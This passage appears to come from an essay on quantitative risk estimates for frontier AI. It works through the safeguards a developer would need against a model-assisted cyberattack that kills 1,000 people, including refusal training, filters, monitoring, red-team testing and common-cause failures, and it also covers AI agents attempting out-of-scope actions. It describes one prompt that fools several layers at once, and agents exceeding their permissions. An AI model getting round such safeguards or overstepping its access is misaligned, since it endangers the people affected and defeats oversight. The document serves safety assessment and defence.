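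### The case against numbers

Some critics would rather have no number. People can give a figure more authority than its origin justifies. Compton's still circulates, although Bethe thought Compton had invented it. Developers also have a reason to report low probabilities, and an assessment can merely approve what a company has already decided, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for frontier AI could have the same problem when developers write them only at release. A precise-looking probability could make such a document more persuasive without making the system safer.

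The reply is that a decision to release a model already implies a judgement about its risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies whose frameworks gave no probabilities were assuming that any risk left out was small enough to ignore. They want developers to state a number, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more, in large part so that outsiders can dispute it. They also expect honest figures to show that continued development is reckless, but a reader who doubts that can still accept their case for publishing the figures.

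*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who have to choose can't avoid rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who objected to *Challenger*'s launch had no large trials to rely on either.

The critics are right that a low estimate should not be enough to secure approval, but giving no estimate is worse, because then nobody can check it. The Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was badly wrong, and Feynman could expose it because they had stated it. The incentive to report low estimates is harder to remove, but Ord and colleagues suggest a check that would help. If the model behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. A developer that expects its agents to cause a disaster once in 10,000 years should also have to forecast how many minor breaches they will commit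 next month. If there are ten times as many as it predicted, its disaster estimate deserves much less trust.

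## Worked example: from a severe harm to the safeguards it requires

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI model that could help attackers disable systems that people's lives depend on. The developer wants to know which safeguards it needs to limit the risk of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. Inputs without a named source are illustrative.

### The basic calculation

Dividing the total limit of 1 in 100,000 a year equally among ten developers with ten scenarios each gives the developer a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for this scenario.

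The initiating event is a serious attempt, meaning a campaign in which one capable group uses the developer's model. The developer expects two a year. If nothing hindered the attackers' use of the model, 1 attempt in 100 would cause the harm, so the unprotected rate is

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year,

or one catastrophe every 50 years. The safeguards must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 0.02 / 0.0000001 = 200,000.

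The required risk reduction is greater than engineers ask of almost any equipment. SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, covers risk reduction factors only up to 100,000. If attacks came at random times, safeguards that stopped every attack while running could be down for only about two and a half minutes a year.

The developer has three protection layers: the model's training to refuse harmful requests, a separate filter, and account monitoring that leads to bans. If each fails in 1 campaign in 10, independently of the others, the rate falls to

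0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00002 per year,

which is 200 times the limit. Six such layers would meet it.

The developer can estimate how often the layers fail by paying testers to act as attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which specialists write a representative set of harmful requests and the developer records how long testers need to get useful answers. The testers keep their accounts, because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost to the recorded time. The procedure covers attackers who are novices with less than $30,000, so the testers only have to be more competent than amateurs. A group that could kill 1,000 people with a cyberattack may be much more skilled, and suitable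 testers would be harder to find.

The 1 in 100 chance of success already reflects the target's own defences, such as firewalls and offline backups, so the developer can't count them again as protection layers. It must also include the contribution from any initiating event that bypasses its layers. If thieves stole the model's weights once in 1,000 years and made one attempt each time with the same chance of success, theft alone would add 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit. The calculations below leave theft out.

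### When layers fail together

Multiplying the three failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that this can defeat the purpose of having more than one component. For example, a prompt that fools both the model and a similar filter may also leave nothing suspicious for the account monitor to detect.

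IEC 61508 suggests allowing for this with the beta-factor model. The model assigns a fraction β of each layer's failures to causes that disable every layer at once and treats the rest as independent. If each of three layers fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1 in 93. The catastrophe rate is then about 0.00021 a year, roughly 2,150 times the limit.

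Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would only lower the result to about 2,010 times the limit, and no number of such layers could bring it below 2,000.

Analysts can estimate β by scoring a system's features. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a method for nuclear plants in which β ranges from 0.1% for the best scores to 30% for the worst. Safeguards that one company trains on similar data and updates together would probably score badly. Even 30% may be too low for them, because an attacker looks for a method that defeats every layer.

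A shared cause may also disable two layers but leave the third working. The alpha-factor model allows for this by estimating the fraction of failures that involve exactly one, two or three components. If half of each layer's shared failures affected only one other layer, the result would fall to about 1,300 times the limit. But analysts seldom have the data to estimate these fractions. They usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about shared failures, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013).

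The developer can at least check whether its layers are close to independent. Suppose testers find 100 methods that defeat the model's refusals and then try each one against the filter and the account monitoring. About one method should defeat both if the layers are independent, and about 11 should if β is 10%. The sample is large enough to distinguish these cases, unless most of the methods are variants of the same trick.

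### Which input decides the outcome

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result depends on it. The table starts from the three-layer case with β at 10%. The ranges are wide because nobody has a record of such attacks.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 215 to 21,500 |
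| Chance that an unhindered attempt causes the harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 21 to 21,500 |
| Failure probability of each layer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to 3 in 10 | 200 to 9,900 |
| Shared part of each layer's failures (β) | 10% | 0.1% to 30% | 220 to 6,100 |

The chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds has the largest effect on the result because its range is the widest. The developer can decide without settling that chance, since three layers of this kind are not enough for any reasonable values of the inputs. No change to a single input brings the result near the limit, and the two most helpful changes together would still leave it at twice the limit.

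Now suppose the developer proposes six layers that each fail 1 time in 10. If they are independent, the rate is a fifth of the limit. Ten times as many attempts, or a tenfold higher chance of success, would raise it to twice the limit. Shared failures matter far more:

| Shared part of each layer's failures | Result with six layers, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
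| 1% | 200 |
| 10% | 2,000 |

The decision therefore depends mainly on β. The six layers would meet the limit only if no more than about 1 in 25,000 of each layer's failures were shared. Testing could hardly establish this. By the rule of three, the developer would need to run 600,000 realistic, independent test campaigns, none of which got past all six layers, to show that the layers together fail at most once in 200,000.

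The British nuclear cap on software claims is one failure in 10,000 demands. If a reviewer applied that cap to all the developer's software safeguards together, the calculated frequency of harm would be 20 times the limit, however many layers there were. The remaining reduction would have to come from fewer attempts, a less capable model or protection outside the software.

### Counting only the added risk

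Some of the attackers would attack even without the model, so Clymer and colleagues subtract the existing risk from the risk that remains once the model is available with its safeguards.

Suppose the groups behind the two attempts would cause 0.002 catastrophes a year without the model. An unprotected model would then add 0.018 a year. If attackers whom the safeguards block return to their other methods, the model adds risk only when the safeguards fail:

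0.0107 × 0.018 ≈ 0.00019 per year.

This is about 1,930 times the limit instead of 2,150, so the change makes little difference. It matters more if the attackers have good alternatives to the model. If they would cause 0.019 catastrophes a year without it, the added risk is about 107 times the limit. To meet the limit with these safeguards, the developer would have to show that the attackers would be at least 99.95% as dangerous without its model. At 99%, the added risk is still 21 times the limit, and no panel of experts could reliably tell the two percentages apart.

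Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long they delay an attacker, which is more realistic than assuming that each one either stops the attacker or does nothing. In a simplified example, an attack takes 24 months without AI, 16 months with a protected model and 10 months with an unprotected one. If 5% of would-be attackers would persist for 24 months, 10% for 16 and 20% for 10, the protected model adds 5 attacks per 100 would-be attackers and the unprotected model adds 15. This kind of estimate suits attackers who might give up, but it is less reassuring about a well-funded group prepared to spend years on an attack.

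### When agents often exceed their permissions

For harm that an AI agent causes without a human attacker, the initiating event may be common and easy to count. Suppose the developer's agents attempt 10,000 out-of-scope actions a year and access controls stop 99 in 100, so 100 succeed. Keeping the risk of a disaster with 1,000 deaths to 1 in 10 million a year then requires that no more than 1 in a billion of these successful actions escalate into one.

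Three years without a disaster would give the developer 300 harmless incidents. By the rule of three, these exclude only escalation rates above 1 in 100, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean one disaster a year. The developer would have to rely on judgement for the remaining factor of 10 million.

The developer can test part of that judgement by dividing escalation into stages and counting those that happen often enough. An agent might first obtain a password, then enter another organisation's systems, then reach equipment that controls something physical. If only one of the 100 actions a year reaches another organisation's systems, the developer has to judge only the steps after that. The chance that such a breach leads to disaster must still be below 1 in 10 million.

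### What a reviewer can conclude from a gap

When a fuel depot misses its target, the analyst adds or improves a layer and repeats the calculation, as Chambers describes. In the cyberattack case, a new layer that fails 1 time in 10 and shares no weakness with the existing ones would reduce the result from 2,150 to 215 times the limit. To get below the limit, the developer would need four such layers, all independent of one another. One might be a person who reviews suspicious accounts without relying on the filter's output, but it is hard to think of three more.

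A safeguard can also make an attack less deadly. Jahanian recommends considering each possible outcome of such a safeguard, because an accident still happens even if it kills fewer people. Suppose new emergency power supplies would reduce deaths from 1,000 to 100 in nine attacks out of ten. Attacks that kill 1,000 people would then occur at 215 times their limit. If the limit for attacks that kill 100 is ten times higher, those attacks would occur at about 190 times their limit.

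The developer could instead restrict use, for example by offering the model's strongest hacking abilities only to organisations it has checked. If this reduced serious attempts from two a year to one every 50 years, the result would still be about 21 times the limit. Clymer and colleagues treat restricted access as an extreme measure, but it is probably the best place to start when the gap is this large.

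Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision. A few months of testing might settle a case at twice the limit. Here, new evidence would have to lower the estimated chance of success from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 215,000, which is very unlikely.

A regulator might also decide that the limit is too strict. To approve the model with its three layers, it would have to allow this developer about one catastrophe every 4,700 years from this scenario. If it gave all ten developers the same allowance for each of their ten scenarios, it would permit about one catastrophe every 47 years. The developer should not relax the limit itself. A regulator that considers AI's benefits worth this risk should say so publicly and give its reasons.

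If none of these measures closes the gap, the developer should not release the model in its current form, but may still be able to release a version without the dangerous abilities. Even a result below the limit would not guarantee approval, since the argument behind it could be wrong.

### Signs of a calculation fitted to its answer

A reviewer also has to judge whether the analyst chose the inputs to reach the limit. The fuel tank studies that HSE reviewed in 2009 contain several warning signs. One company calculated a frequency of 4.8 in 100,000 a year and claimed that this approached the broadly acceptable level. The reviewers took that level to be about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, so the company's figure was about 48 times higher than the level it claimed to approach.

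The same study credited staff training with a fivefold reduction in risk, and the fire alarm and emergency procedures with a twofold reduction. The reviewers thought neither belonged in the calculation, and removing both would have increased the estimated risk tenfold. But the study also assumed that the tank-gauging system failed once every two years, which the reviewers considered too cautious. Poor inputs therefore don't prove that an analyst was aiming for a particular answer. The reviewers still thought the study's main recommendation, a SIL 2 shut-off system, was reasonable.

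Some studies used the same fact several times, citing low staffing as a reason nobody would be near an explosion and again as a reason nobody would die.

Analysts took values from a standard without justifying them, including a failure probability of exactly 0.1 for both the gauge and the operator. The round numbers for the three AI layers have the same fault, and a real developer would have to replace them with test results.

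Citing a second source may not solve the problem. Chambers and Pearson warn that when two sources give the same value, one has often copied the other. They also found studies that based the chance of a petrol cloud igniting on data from blowouts at offshore platforms. Estimating a filter's failure rate from ordinary users' conversations would be a similar error.

A reviewer should be especially suspicious if an input changed after the first result missed the limit. The reviewer can find such changes by asking for dated versions of the calculation. The analyst may have had a good reason for the change, but should be able to point to evidence that was not available when the first version was written.

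### When to make a new estimate

A new model version requires a new estimate, because it may raise both the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that the layers fail. A change to a safeguard or a newly published method of getting past one also requires a new estimate. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep looking for such methods after release, including on social media and black markets, and that the developer act before the estimated risk passes the threshold.

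In their example, the developer has a month to correct a problem and must put an upper bound on the risk if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that time. In the cyberattack case, a month without safeguards would carry a 1 in 600 chance of catastrophe, as much risk as the limit allows over almost 17,000 years. One day would carry as much as the limit allows over nearly 550 years. The developer would therefore need a way to switch off the dangerous abilities within minutes.

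The developer should also make a new estimate after a precursor, even one that caused no harm. When the NRC assesses a deficiency at a nuclear plant, it adjusts the probability of common-cause failure because the same deficiency could have affected the backup components. In the cyberattack case with β at 10%, if one layer has failed, the chance that the other two have also failed is about 11%, compared with 1% if the layers were independent. The developer should check all three layers before repairing the first and continuing.

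Near misses can also show that the estimate was wrong. With the same inputs, a campaign should defeat exactly two of the three layers about once every 23 years. The probability of two such campaigns in one year is only about 1 in 1,000, so if that happened, the attackers would probably be more active, or the layers weaker, than the developer assumed.

The estimate can become outdated if the attackers change, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. A new group may start using the model, or existing groups may move to an open-weight model whose use the developer can't see. Murray and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the damage that attacks cause each year. A risk model needs review if it predicts ten times as much damage as before AI and no increase appears, or if it predicts no change and damage rises tenfold.
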